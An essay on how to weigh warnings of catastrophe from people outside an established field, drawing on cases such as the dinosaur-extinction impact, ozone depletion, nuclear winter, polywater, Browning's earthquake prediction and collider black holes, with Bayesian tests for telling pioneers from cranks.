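Geologists were slow to accept that large objects hit Earth. In 1891 Grove Karl Gilbert, chief geologist of the US Geological Survey, examined what is now called Meteor Crater in Arizona and decided that a steam explosion had made it. Daniel Barringer, a mining entrepreneur, thought an iron meteorite had made it and spent years drilling for the metal. He was right about the impact but never found enough metal to make his fortune, because the impact had destroyed most of the meteorite. In 1960 the geologist Eugene Shoemaker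 and two colleagues reported that the crater contained coesite, a kind of silica that forms only under enormous pressure, and most geologists came to agree with Barringer.

In 1956 M. W. de Laubenfels, a zoologist who studied sponges, suggested that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1973 the chemist Harold Urey blamed a comet. Neither had a measurement that paleontologists could check.

The team that found one included the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two nuclear chemists, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel. They wanted to know how long it had taken for a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction to form near Gubbio, Italy. They measured its iridium, a metal that is rare in Earth's crust but reaches the ground slowly in dust from space. *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez et al., 1980) reported about 30 times the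 normal level in Italy and 160 times in Denmark, far too much for ordinary dust.

They then estimated the size of the object. At Gubbio the layer held about 8 billionths of a gram of iridium per square centimeter. Over the whole planet, that is about 40,000 tons. Stony meteorites contain about half a gram of iridium per ton, so an object containing 40,000 tons of it would weigh about 80 billion tons. But probably only a fifth or so of the object's material rose high enough to spread around the world, so the whole object would have weighed nearly 400 billion tons and been about 7 kilometers wide. Combining this with other methods, the team estimated a width of about 10 kilometers. They thought the dust had blocked sunlight and stopped plants from growing.

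Paleontologists were the recognized experts on why the dinosaurs died out, but they disagreed about the cause. Luis Alvarez recalled a journal editor who said he had published several papers on the cause in recent years, so all but one of them had to be wrong. Many paleontologists thought the extinction had been gradual, and some geologists blamed volcanic eruptions in India. But they could check the claim that an asteroid impact was responsible without trusting Alvarez's team, and other groups soon began looking for iridium.

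The crater took longer to identify. In 1978 Glen Penfield, a geophysicist looking for oil in Mexico, noticed a huge buried ring at Chicxulub, on the Yucatán coast. He and Antonio Camargo described it at a conference of exploration geophysicists in 1981, but many crater specialists were at another meeting. Ten years later, in 1991, Alan Hildebrand and colleagues connected the ring, about 180 kilometers wide, with the extinction. Anyone who took the lack of a known crater as evidence against the impact during those ten years was overestimating how well two branches of geology shared their findings.

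In 2010 a group of 41 scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that the Chicxulub impact had caused the extinction, which geologists now date to 66 million years ago (Astronomy, *June 6, 1980*, 2025). Researchers still debate how much the eruptions in India contributed.

An expert community also formed around the danger of future impacts. Shoemaker and Eleanor Helin had begun a small telescope search in 1973. In 1992 a NASA committee proposed an international search called Spaceguard, a name from an Arthur C. Clarke novel. Two years later, astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide within ten years, and it met that goal a few years late. None of the large asteroids discovered so far is on course to hit Earth in the next century. Astronomers have found fewer than half of the near-Earth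 asteroids at least 140 meters wide, which could destroy a region.

### The ozone layer

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist, had studied radioactive atoms for the US Atomic Energy Commission since 1956. He recalls in The Scientist's *Atmospheric Chemistry* that in 1973 he asked the commission to let him study chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. Other scientists had detected traces of CFCs in the air two years earlier. Mario Molina, a young chemist, joined Rowland in 1973.

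Nobody had the job of finding out where CFCs ended up, but atmospheric chemists already knew most of what was needed to work it out. Paul Crutzen and Harold Johnston had shown that nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Researchers were also studying whether supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland talked to Johnston about their CFC work before publishing it in *Nature* in 1974.

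Their argument began with the fact that CFCs hardly react with anything and don't wash out in rain. The gases therefore drift upward for years until, 20 to 40 kilometers above the ground, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom to destroy another. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If production continued at the 1972 rate of about 0.8 million tons a year, their concentration would rise to 10 to 30 times its existing level. Other researchers thought the nitric oxide expected from a fleet of supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone by 6 percent. CFCs would eventually release chlorine about as fast as the aircraft would release nitric oxide, and the key reaction was about six times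 faster with chlorine. The next year, Molina and Rowland put the eventual ozone loss from CFCs at up to 15 or 20 percent.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, four years after the warning, but the size of the danger remained uncertain. Between 1979 and 1984, reports from the US National Academy of Sciences lowered the expected ozone loss from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. Then in 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, which none of the models had predicted. Molina and Rowland had warned in 1974 that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on solid particles. Such reactions on polar cloud particles turned out to explain the Antarctic loss.

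Governments acted before they had that explanation. They adopted a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed to limit CFCs in September 1987, as *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987) records. That same month, research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied the Antarctic loss to chlorine. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

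### Nuclear winter

By 1980 military researchers had been studying the effects of nuclear weapons for decades and knew a great deal about blast and radiation. A 1975 National Academy of Sciences report had also covered dust and damage to ozone, but not smoke.

Crutzen and John Birks, a chemist at the University of Colorado, noticed the omission while writing an article on the atmosphere after a nuclear war for the Swedish journal *Ambio*. In 1982 they estimated that if a million square kilometers of forest burned, the fires would produce 200 to 400 million tons of smoke. The smoke would reduce the sunlight reaching the ground at noon in summer to between 1/2 and 1/150 of normal. The range is wide because smoke dims light exponentially. If one layer of smoke lets through a tenth of the light, two layers let through a hundredth.

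In 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, calculated how a nuclear war would affect temperatures. They were atmospheric and planetary scientists, and several had modeled the dust from an asteroid impact after the Alvarez paper. They found that a 5,000-megaton war could lower temperatures far from the sea to between −15 and −25°C. But they modeled the atmosphere as a single vertical column, which left out the seasons and the winds that carry heat from the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found less than half as much cooling, which some people began to call a nuclear autumn.

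The severity of a nuclear winter is still unresolved. It depends on how much would burn, how much soot the fires would make, and above all how high the soot would rise. Rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can last for years. Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2007 that 150 million tons of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world by an average of 7 to 8°C for several years. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory modeled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to affect the climate much. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos group had assumed too little fuel.

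Evidence from real fires is mixed on whether smoke would reach the stratosphere. Smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells stayed low in 1991, although Sagan had feared it would rise. In 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further, though neither these fires nor the Kuwaiti ones were much like a burning city.

### Why planners left out fire

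Lynn Eden, a sociologist at Stanford, studied a related omission in her 2004 book *Whole World on Fire*. For about half a century, American planners counted only blast when they estimated how much damage a nuclear weapon would do. Eden argues that fire from large weapons would usually destroy two to five times as much area as blast. If so, planners underestimated how many people an attack would kill and may have asked for more weapons than they needed.

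Planners said that fire damage was too unpredictable to count because it depends on the weather and on what buildings contain. Eden thinks it remained hard to predict because it got far less research than blast. During the Second World War, American air officers wanted to destroy chosen targets with high explosives, so they recruited people who understood blast. After the war, their successors paid for blast tests and turned the results into handbooks. Fire protection engineers had helped plan the burning of German and Japanese cities, but they had little influence on the later work. In the 1980s, the physicist Harold Brode and colleagues developed a way to predict fire damage. The government came close to using it but dropped the plan in the early 1990s.

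A planner could defend leaving fire out when choosing weapons, since someone who must be sure of destroying a target should count only the damage he can rely on. That reasoning doesn't justify leaving fire out of estimates of how many people would die. Eden's study counts against deferring to experts merely because a question falls within their field. The planners worked on weapon effects full time, with large budgets and secret data, yet their silence about fire was almost no evidence that fire was unimportant.

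### Training in an adjacent field

| Warning | Training of those who raised it | Who owned the question | Time to general acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 1938 | Engineering and physics | Meteorologists, in part | About 60 years |
| Impact extinction, 1980 | Physics, geology and nuclear chemistry | Paleontologists | 11 to 30 years |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | Chemistry | Nobody, but atmospheric chemists were close | 11 to 14 years |
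| Nuclear winter, 1982 | Atmospheric chemistry and planetary science | Military researchers, who had left out smoke | Severity still disputed |

Most of the people who turned out to be right had trained in an adjacent field and used its accepted methods. Asaro and Michel measured iridium with a standard nuclear chemistry technique, and Molina and Rowland relied largely on reaction rates that other chemists had published. Critics could check their results without accepting a new way of reasoning. Acceptance also came sooner when the checks were quick. A laboratory could measure iridium in months, but Callendar's critics needed decades of better data.

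Callendar looks like the exception. The history of science magazine Distillations describes him as an outsider to the scientific establishment and says bias limited the influence of his work. The historian James Rodger Fleming gives a different impression in *Callendar, Guy Stewart*. Callendar's father was a well-known physicist at Imperial College in London, where Callendar himself studied mechanics and mathematics and worked in the physics department. He published on steam in the *Philosophical Transactions*, a leading British scientific journal. He also became a fellow of the Royal Meteorological Society, sat on its council and worked with a Cambridge physicist on how gases absorb infrared radiation.

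Some of this came later, since the infrared research dates from the Second World War. But by 1938 he already had a scientific training and knew a great deal about heat and water vapor, and the meteorologists' own journal published his paper. He was an outsider to meteorology but not to science, so he fits the pattern fairly well. Prejudice also explains less of the delay than it seems to, since experts rejected Arrhenius's version of the theory for much the same reasons, and Arrhenius won a Nobel Prize.

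The warnings about AI before 2015 only partly fit the pattern. Turing, Wiener and Good were eminent in adjacent fields, but Yudkowsky was self-taught, and none of them had physical evidence like the iridium layer that critics could measure.

The pattern may also reflect whom scientists listen to more than who is right. Eunice Foote, an American painter and amateur scientist, found in 1856 that carbon dioxide traps heat and suggested that more of it would warm the planet. Scientists ignored her, and the physicist John Tyndall rediscovered the effect three years later. If he hadn't, her paper might have stayed forgotten. Other untrained people may have been right and left no record.

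People remember Callendar, the Alvarezes, and Molina and Rowland because they succeeded. Their stories, like the AI case, therefore can't show how often such warnings are true or how much weight to give training in an adjacent field. Suppose 90 percent of true warnings come from people with such training. If 30 percent of false warnings do too, the training triples the odds that a warning is true, but if 90 percent do, it doesn't change the odds. Finding the percentage for false warnings requires counting the warnings that proved false.

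## Outsider alarms about catastrophe that proved unfounded or overblown

People forget most warnings that come to nothing. The ones they remember usually appeared in a popular book or a famous journal, or included a date for the catastrophe.

### Famine in the 1970s

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade. He also doubted that India would soon be able to feed itself, but its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

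Demographers, agricultural economists and plant breeders had studied food supplies for decades, so the question belonged to expert communities, but the experts disagreed. The agronomist William Paddock and his brother had written a book forecasting famine by 1975. Other plant scientists, led by Norman Borlaug, were already introducing high-yielding wheat in India and Pakistan. The world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year, so someone who consulted both camps had good reason to worry. Ehrlich's main mistake was to be certain when the experts' disagreement gave him no reason to be.

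Ehrlich had given a date, so by 1980 anyone could see that he had been wrong. Yet in 2009 he and his wife Anne wrote that the book had been too optimistic about the future. Fear of overpopulation also helped to justify coercive programs. In one of them, India sterilized more than six million men in 1976, many of them under pressure.

### Polywater

In the 1960s a Soviet group led by the chemist Boris Deryagin reported that water condensed in very thin glass tubes became a dense liquid with strange properties. Some American chemists thought its molecules had joined into long chains, and the liquid became known as polywater. According to Distillations, the British scientist J. D. Bernal called it the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century, though many other scientists doubted it was real.

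In 1969 Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, warned in a letter to *Nature* that polywater might be the most dangerous material on Earth. Time's *Unnatural Water* describes his fear that escaped polywater could feed on ordinary water, end all life and leave the planet a "reasonable facsimile of Venus." The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* suggests that without his letter, the press would soon have lost interest in polywater.

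Researchers who believed in polywater did not share his alarm. Ellis Lippincott, one of its leading American investigators, thought the danger was slight. Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* reports that his colleague Robert Stromberg was among many scientists who found such fears illogical. Water has been in contact with quartz all over the Earth for billions of years, so if quartz could make polywater, and polywater could convert ordinary water, the oceans would have changed long ago.

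Chemical analysis settled the matter within about four years. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* reports that Deryagin's group found silicon or other contaminants in even the cleanest samples, and that he then conceded that impurities explained the liquid's properties.

Donahoe had reasoned from a false claim that some experts believed. His advice, to handle polywater like a deadly virus until someone had shown it was safe, was more defensible than his fear. The world's laboratories had made only tiny amounts, so researchers would have lost almost nothing by sealing it up for a few years.

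### Earthquakes on schedule

In *The Jupiter Effect* (1974), John Gribbin, who had trained as an astrophysicist, and Stephen Plagemann predicted that an alignment of the planets in 1982 could set off a great earthquake in California. They argued that the planets would raise tides on the Sun, which would increase solar activity. The increased activity, they said, would disturb the Earth's atmosphere and slightly change the speed of the Earth's rotation, which would jolt the San Andreas Fault.

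*The Jupiter Effect*, a 1974 book by John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann, warned that an alignment of the planets in 1982 could increase activity on the Sun and, through its effects on Earth, trigger a great earthquake in California. The question had belonged to astronomers and seismologists from the beginning, and astronomers thought even the first link, from the planets to the Sun, was very weak. The planets raise tides of only about a millimeter on the Sun, and in 1982 they would be spread over roughly a quarter of a circle, not lined up. Gribbin withdrew the theory in 1980, and no great earthquake came.

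Seismologists owned the question raised by Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology. Browning gave a 50 percent chance to an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, within two days of December 2–3, 1990, when the Sun and Moon would pull unusually hard on the Earth's crust. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) reports that nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction. Two of the report's four authors had done so publicly at the time.

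The normal chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any two-day period is about 1 in 60,000. To raise that to 50 percent, Browning needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 60,000. But the tidal pull would be only 0.6 percent stronger than on a day in 1982 and slightly weaker than on a day in 1964, and no significant earthquake had occurred on either day. Researchers had looked for a link between tides and earthquakes since the 1840s, and the most careful studies had found no meaningful link.

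Browning also claimed to have predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989. A recording showed he had said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world at about that time, and perhaps a volcano or two. About 110 earthquakes that strong happen every year, so the chance of at least one in any five-day period is 78 percent.

In May 1990 emergency officials asked the US government's council for evaluating earthquake predictions to examine Browning's. The council thought the prediction scientifically insignificant and declined, as it had with most of the 300 or so others it had received since 1977. Meanwhile David Stewart, a geophysicist who ran a university earthquake center, told reporters that Browning deserved serious attention. The council published a detailed rebuttal in October, about six weeks before the predicted date. The same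 month, newspapers revealed that Stewart had promoted a psychic's earthquake predictions in the 1970s.

By then the alarm had spread too far to stop. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance, and many schools closed. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or greater occurred anywhere on Earth between November 25 and December 10. Spence and colleagues had the impression, which they admit was subjective, that people were calmer around Memphis, where the university had repeatedly rebutted the prediction. The council had been silent early on because its members thought the answer too obvious to publish, not because experts had no answer.

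### Particle colliders

In 1999 Walter Wagner, who had worked in radiation safety, asked in a letter to *Scientific American* whether a new collider at Brookhaven, New York, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into strange matter. People raised the same fears before a larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider, opened near Geneva in 2008. Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop it, and a judge dismissed the case.

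Particle physicists owned the question, but they also wanted the machines, so their assurances alone weren't worth much. Their main argument relied on observations that people outside the field could check:

1. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly cause collisions like those in a collider. A proton with energy E that hits a proton at rest makes √(2Emc²) available, where mc² is the energy in a proton's mass. The LHC's planned head-on collisions would have 14 trillion electronvolts, and a cosmic ray of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts matches that.
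2. So many cosmic rays of at least that energy have hit the Earth that nature has carried out the LHC's whole program at least 100,000 times. The Earth still exists.
3. However, anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet. A head-on collision could create something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.
4. The Earth would stop a fast black hole if it had an electric charge, but perhaps not if it was neutral. White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop neutral ones too. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano calculated that any such black hole able to destroy the Earth within billions of years would destroy some of these stars much sooner. Astronomers can see many that are very old.

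The last step also addresses a weakness in the second step. Nobody could observe that their own planet had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, but people can observe whether distant stars survive.

Standard theory also implies that the LHC can't make black holes, and that any it did make would evaporate almost instantly.

It is harder to say how safe this makes a collider. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, had put the risk from heavy-ion colliders such as Brookhaven's below 1 in 50 million. In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent objected that, with six billion people alive, this limit still allowed for an expected 120 deaths. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford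 conference.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should accept such a figure as the final answer. It is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is correct, but the theory, the model or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

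Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1 million chance of disaster. The total chance of disaster is then 1 in 10 billion, which is 10³⁰ times Mangano's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

This is a good reason to distrust very small probability estimates, but it doesn't show that colliders are dangerous. A mistake in a proof of safety would not be evidence that black holes will form, so the chance of disaster given a flaw may be far lower than one in a million. Independent safety arguments also help, because all of them would have to be wrong for a disaster to happen. An outsider in 2008 had reason to ask for a careful safety review and to read it, but no good reason to expect disaster after that.

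### Nanotechnology and the year 2000

The engineer Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny self-copying machines might escape and consume all living things. No expert community studied such machines, although the chemist Richard Smalley later argued that the ones Drexler imagined couldn't be built. Drexler withdrew much of his warning in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix wrote that a runaway accident was unlikely because manufacturers would have no need for machines that could copy themselves in the wild. They still thought that someone might build such a machine on purpose, and no experiment has tested that remaining concern.

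Programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on January 1, 2000. That doesn't show how large the original danger was, because successful repairs would have prevented serious failures either way. Comparing countries is more useful. Italy and Russia did much less to prepare and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But both countries could also use software that American companies had already repaired.

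### Alarms that already had an answer

| Alarm | Training of those who raised it | Who owned the question | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine, 1968 | Biology | Demographers and agricultural scientists, who disagreed | Harvests in the 1970s |
| Polywater, 1969 | Physics | Physical chemists, who disagreed | Chemical analysis |
| Planetary alignment, 1974 | Astrophysics | Astronomers and seismologists, who rejected it | Withdrawal, then the date |
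| New Madrid earthquake, 1990 | Zoology | Seismologists, who rejected it | The date |
| Colliders, 1999–2008 | Mostly radiation safety | Particle physicists, who rejected it | The cosmic-ray argument |
| Runaway nanotechnology, 1986 | Engineering | Nobody, but chemists were close | Partly withdrawn |
| Year 2000 | Computing | Programmers, who raised it | Still disputed |

Experts had an answer to three of these alarms, and the people who kept spreading them ignored it. Those cases are a reason to be cautious about claiming that a question has no experts, but they don't show how well outsiders judge questions that really have none. Only the nanotechnology case comes close to testing that.

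Several of the people in the table who raised false alarms had training in an adjacent field, as did most of the people whose warnings proved right. Donahoe was a physicist, for example, and Gribbin knew astronomy. Such training therefore distinguishes true warnings from false ones less reliably than the successes alone would suggest.

### The European review of false alarms

In 2001, the European Environment Agency published a book about early warnings that governments had ignored. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency also looked for cases of needless precaution but found none strong enough to include. The agency named the year-2000 problem as a case to examine later.

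The agency's second volume, in 2013, included a systematic search for false alarms, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment, most of them from a handful of works. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk didn't exist.

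| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators had taken no action | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms concerned saccharin, irradiated food, a corn disease and swine flu. In 1976 a new swine flu strain infected soldiers at an American army base, and experts who met President Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the program because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. Specialists raised this alarm in their own field, so any error rate for outsiders should be compared with the experts' error rate.

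Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their evidence shows that people often dismiss warnings too soon, since the 88 cases they reviewed include global warming and the ozone layer. But their claim that false alarms are rare depends on counting only those that led to regulation. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led British parents to refuse it, but Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. Polywater and the Jupiter effect would be excluded for the same reason.

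The proportion of sound alarms depends heavily on which alarms count as false. Among the real risks and the four accepted false alarms, 88 percent were sound. The figure falls to 65 percent if the 11 unregulated alarms are all counted as false, and to 37 percent if the 32 disputed ones are as well. The list includes only alarms that somebody had already called false, so none of these figures is the proportion of all alarms that are sound.

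### Why remembered cases cannot give a base rate

Nobody knows what proportion of outsiders' warnings of catastrophe are sound. Counting the famous successes and failures doesn't help, because people remember a true warning much more often than a false one. Suppose outsiders raise 1,000 warnings and 20 are true. If historians remember 80 percent of the true ones and 2 percent of the false ones, their list will contain 16 true warnings and about 20 false ones. A reader of that list would conclude that about 45 percent of warnings are true, when the real figure is 2 percent.

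A researcher could do better by starting from records made before anyone knew the outcome, such as the predictions sent to the American earthquake council, the letters that *Nature* published in a given decade, or every book in a national library that warned of a disaster between 1950 and 1990. The researcher would draw warnings at random and note what each one predicted, by what date, who made it and whether experts already studied the question. Other people, who hadn't seen the notes on the author and the experts, would then use rules fixed in advance to decide whether each prediction came true. They would separately count undecided cases and cases where people acted to prevent the disaster.

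The sample would have to be large because true warnings are probably rare. If 4 of 200 warnings proved true, the best estimate would be 2 percent, but the real rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 5 percent. A rate for earthquake predictions might also be a poor guide to warnings about new technology, so the researcher would need a separate sample for each kind of warning.

Even a perfect sample of outsider warnings would omit correct predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to count them. The sample could therefore measure only how often outsiders are right about disasters that people survive. Anyone applying that rate to extinction would have to assume that outsiders judge both kinds of risk about equally well.

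## Telling a pioneer from a crank

A base rate describes outsiders' warnings in general, but someone who hears a warning has to judge a particular claimant. The usual way is to check whether the claim fits the expert consensus, whether the claimant has suitable qualifications, and whether a respected journal has published the work. When no expert community owns the question, there is no consensus, no degree in the subject, and no journal whose editors know whom to ask for a review.

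In *Is my view contrarian?*, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, asked whether experts shared his pessimism about advanced AI. A survey of the most-cited AI authors suggested that they were less worried than he was. But he thought such people knew a lot about current methods and had seldom thought much about long-term effects. He then looked for experts on those effects and found that no standard credential existed. The best candidates, including himself, knew the arguments well but had no special record of correct predictions.

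### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two people who both claim to be experts and who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments each side gives
- agreement from other experts
- other people's assessments of each side's expertise, including formal credentials
- each side's interests and biases
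- each side's track record

Credentials lose the most value when there is no expert community. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because certifiers award it to people who have mastered the methods and facts the certifiers consider basic. If there are no agreed basic methods, nobody can certify that a person has mastered them. A degree in an adjacent field still helps, but only for the part of the question that the field covers.

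Agreement survives only if it is independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as he is, yet a thousand of them add nothing to his word. If X already believes a claim H, then Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Y can fail this condition without always following X. If Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence. The few people who work on an unowned question usually know one another, so a novice should look for someone who reached the same view by a different route, or who thought of new objections to it and answered them.

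A novice can't check most of an expert's technical claims, but he may notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that a skilled debater can look better informed than he is. The science writer Martin Gardner was more doubtful. He wrote in *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science* (1957) that nobody can win an argument with a brilliant crank, who has heard all the objections before, and cited George Bernard Shaw's description of a meeting where a flat-earth speaker silenced every challenger. Arguments are therefore better evidence when the claimant has to answer specialists, in writing, about the parts of the question within their fields.

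Interests are easier to judge, because a novice can ask who pays a person without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A novice can still use this kind of evidence when no expert community owns the question, although a bias that everyone in a small group shares is harder to see.

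Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise. Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, so we can check only a claimant's record on smaller, related predictions.

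### Published tests for cranks and neglected warnings

For Gardner, the main sign of a crank is almost total isolation from other researchers, followed by a tendency toward paranoia. The crank thinks he is a genius, regards his colleagues as fools, believes they are persecuting him, attacks the greatest scientists and best-established theories, and often writes in jargon he has invented. Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* repeats this list and adds that cranks fail to try out their ideas on colleagues, at conferences and in peer-reviewed journals before announcing them.

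Gardner concedes that isolation was not necessarily a bad sign during the Renaissance, when science had no journals or societies. People working today on a question that no expert community owns are in a similar position, so their isolation is weaker evidence against them than it would be against a physicist.

The mathematical physicist John Baez turned similar signs into a half-joking score for revolutionary claims about physics. *The Crackpot Index* gives 1 point for each statement widely agreed to be false and 5 for each one that the claimant keeps making after careful correction. Comparing oneself to Galileo adds 40 points. Claiming to have a revolutionary theory that makes no concrete, testable predictions adds 50, the most for any item.

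*Warnings* (2017), by the former American security officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, is about people they call Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. According to IBM, Clarke and Eddy rate 24 factors as high, medium, low or absent. The four groups of factors cover the warning, the person giving it, the decision-makers and the critics.

Many of these factors help explain why people ignore a warning but are little help in judging whether it is true. For example, decision-makers find it hard to take an unprecedented disaster seriously, whether it is real or imaginary. Other factors concern the claimant, such as relying on data and being a proven technical expert, but expertise is hard to prove when a question has no experts. Clarke told an audience at MIT that Cassandras invite other experts to prove them wrong, MIT News reports.

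One chapter of *Warnings* presents Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra. Bayesian Investor's *Book Review* calls the chapter's account of his concerns fairly good but corrects its claim that nearly every relevant expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, when fewer than half did. Even people looking for neglected warnings can misjudge how much support one has.

The lists also conflict. Gardner counts contempt for colleagues as a sign of a crank, while Clarke and Eddy list an off-putting personality as a trait of a Cassandra. If pioneers and cranks are about equally likely to be unpleasant (a likelihood ratio close to 1), a novice should ignore unpleasantness.

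In *Contrarian Excuses*, an Overcoming Bias post prompted by an argument with Yudkowsky, Hanson criticizes four defenses that contrarians offer: that people laughed at Galileo too, that the experts are biased, that the contrarians have written in more detail than their critics, and that few people who study their work disagree with it. Cranks can use all four as easily as pioneers can. Hanson says that contrarians who want more than the usual low credence should point to outside signs that correlate with being right.

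### Five marks an outsider can check

Five marks from these lists still work without an expert community:

- The claimant accepts what adjacent fields have established, or explains in their own terms why they are wrong. An outsider can check this by asking a specialist about a single step.
- The claimant answers specialists' actual objections instead of weaker versions of them.
- The claimant says in advance what would show that the claim is false.
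- The claimant has admitted specific errors and changed the argument because of them.
- Other people have reached the same view independently, in Goldman's sense.

A claimant can fake an invitation to refute him. Wilbur Voliva, who ruled a religious community in Illinois in the early twentieth century, offered $5,000 to anyone who could prove to him that the Earth was round. His money was safe because he was the judge. Baez's crackpot index gives 10 points for offering such prizes. The experts who reviewed Open Philanthropy's reports were paid whether or not Open Philanthropy accepted their conclusions, which makes an unfavorable answer more likely to come out.

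### What one mark is worth

Suppose 1 in 100 people who raise such warnings is right, and a mark appears in 80 percent of pioneers and 10 percent of cranks. The mark's likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, so it raises the odds that a claimant is right from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7.5 percent. A second, independent mark of the same strength raises the odds to 64:99, or about 39 percent. If the claimant lacks the second mark, the probability falls to just under 2 percent, so counting only the marks in someone's favor is misleading.

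Marks are seldom independent, because a careful person is likely both to answer objections and to admit errors. The second mark should therefore count only for what it adds to the first:

odds after both = odds before × P(first | pioneer) / P(first | crank) × P(second | first, pioneer) / P(second | first, crank)

Suppose that, of the people who answer objections, 90 percent of the pioneers and 60 percent of the cranks also admit errors. Admitting errors then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability that someone is a pioneer from 7.5 to about 11 percent, not 39. If pioneers and cranks who answer objections were equally likely to admit errors, the probability would stay at 7.5 percent.

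The result also depends on the share of all claimants who are right, which nobody knows. If that share is 1 in 1,000, a claimant with two independent marks has only a 6 percent chance of being right.

A 7.5 percent chance that a claimant is a pioneer can still justify an investigation. Among 10,000 claimants, 100 would be pioneers and 9,900 would be cranks. The first mark would be present in 80 of the pioneers and 990 of the cranks. If a thorough check costs $50,000, checking all 1,070 would cost $53.5 million. If finding a true warning early saves $10 million, finding all 80 would save $800 million. The checks would pay for themselves even if they identified only one true warning in ten. But someone who believed all 1,070 claimants without checking would be wrong 990 times.

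### Callendar, Browning and the AI writers

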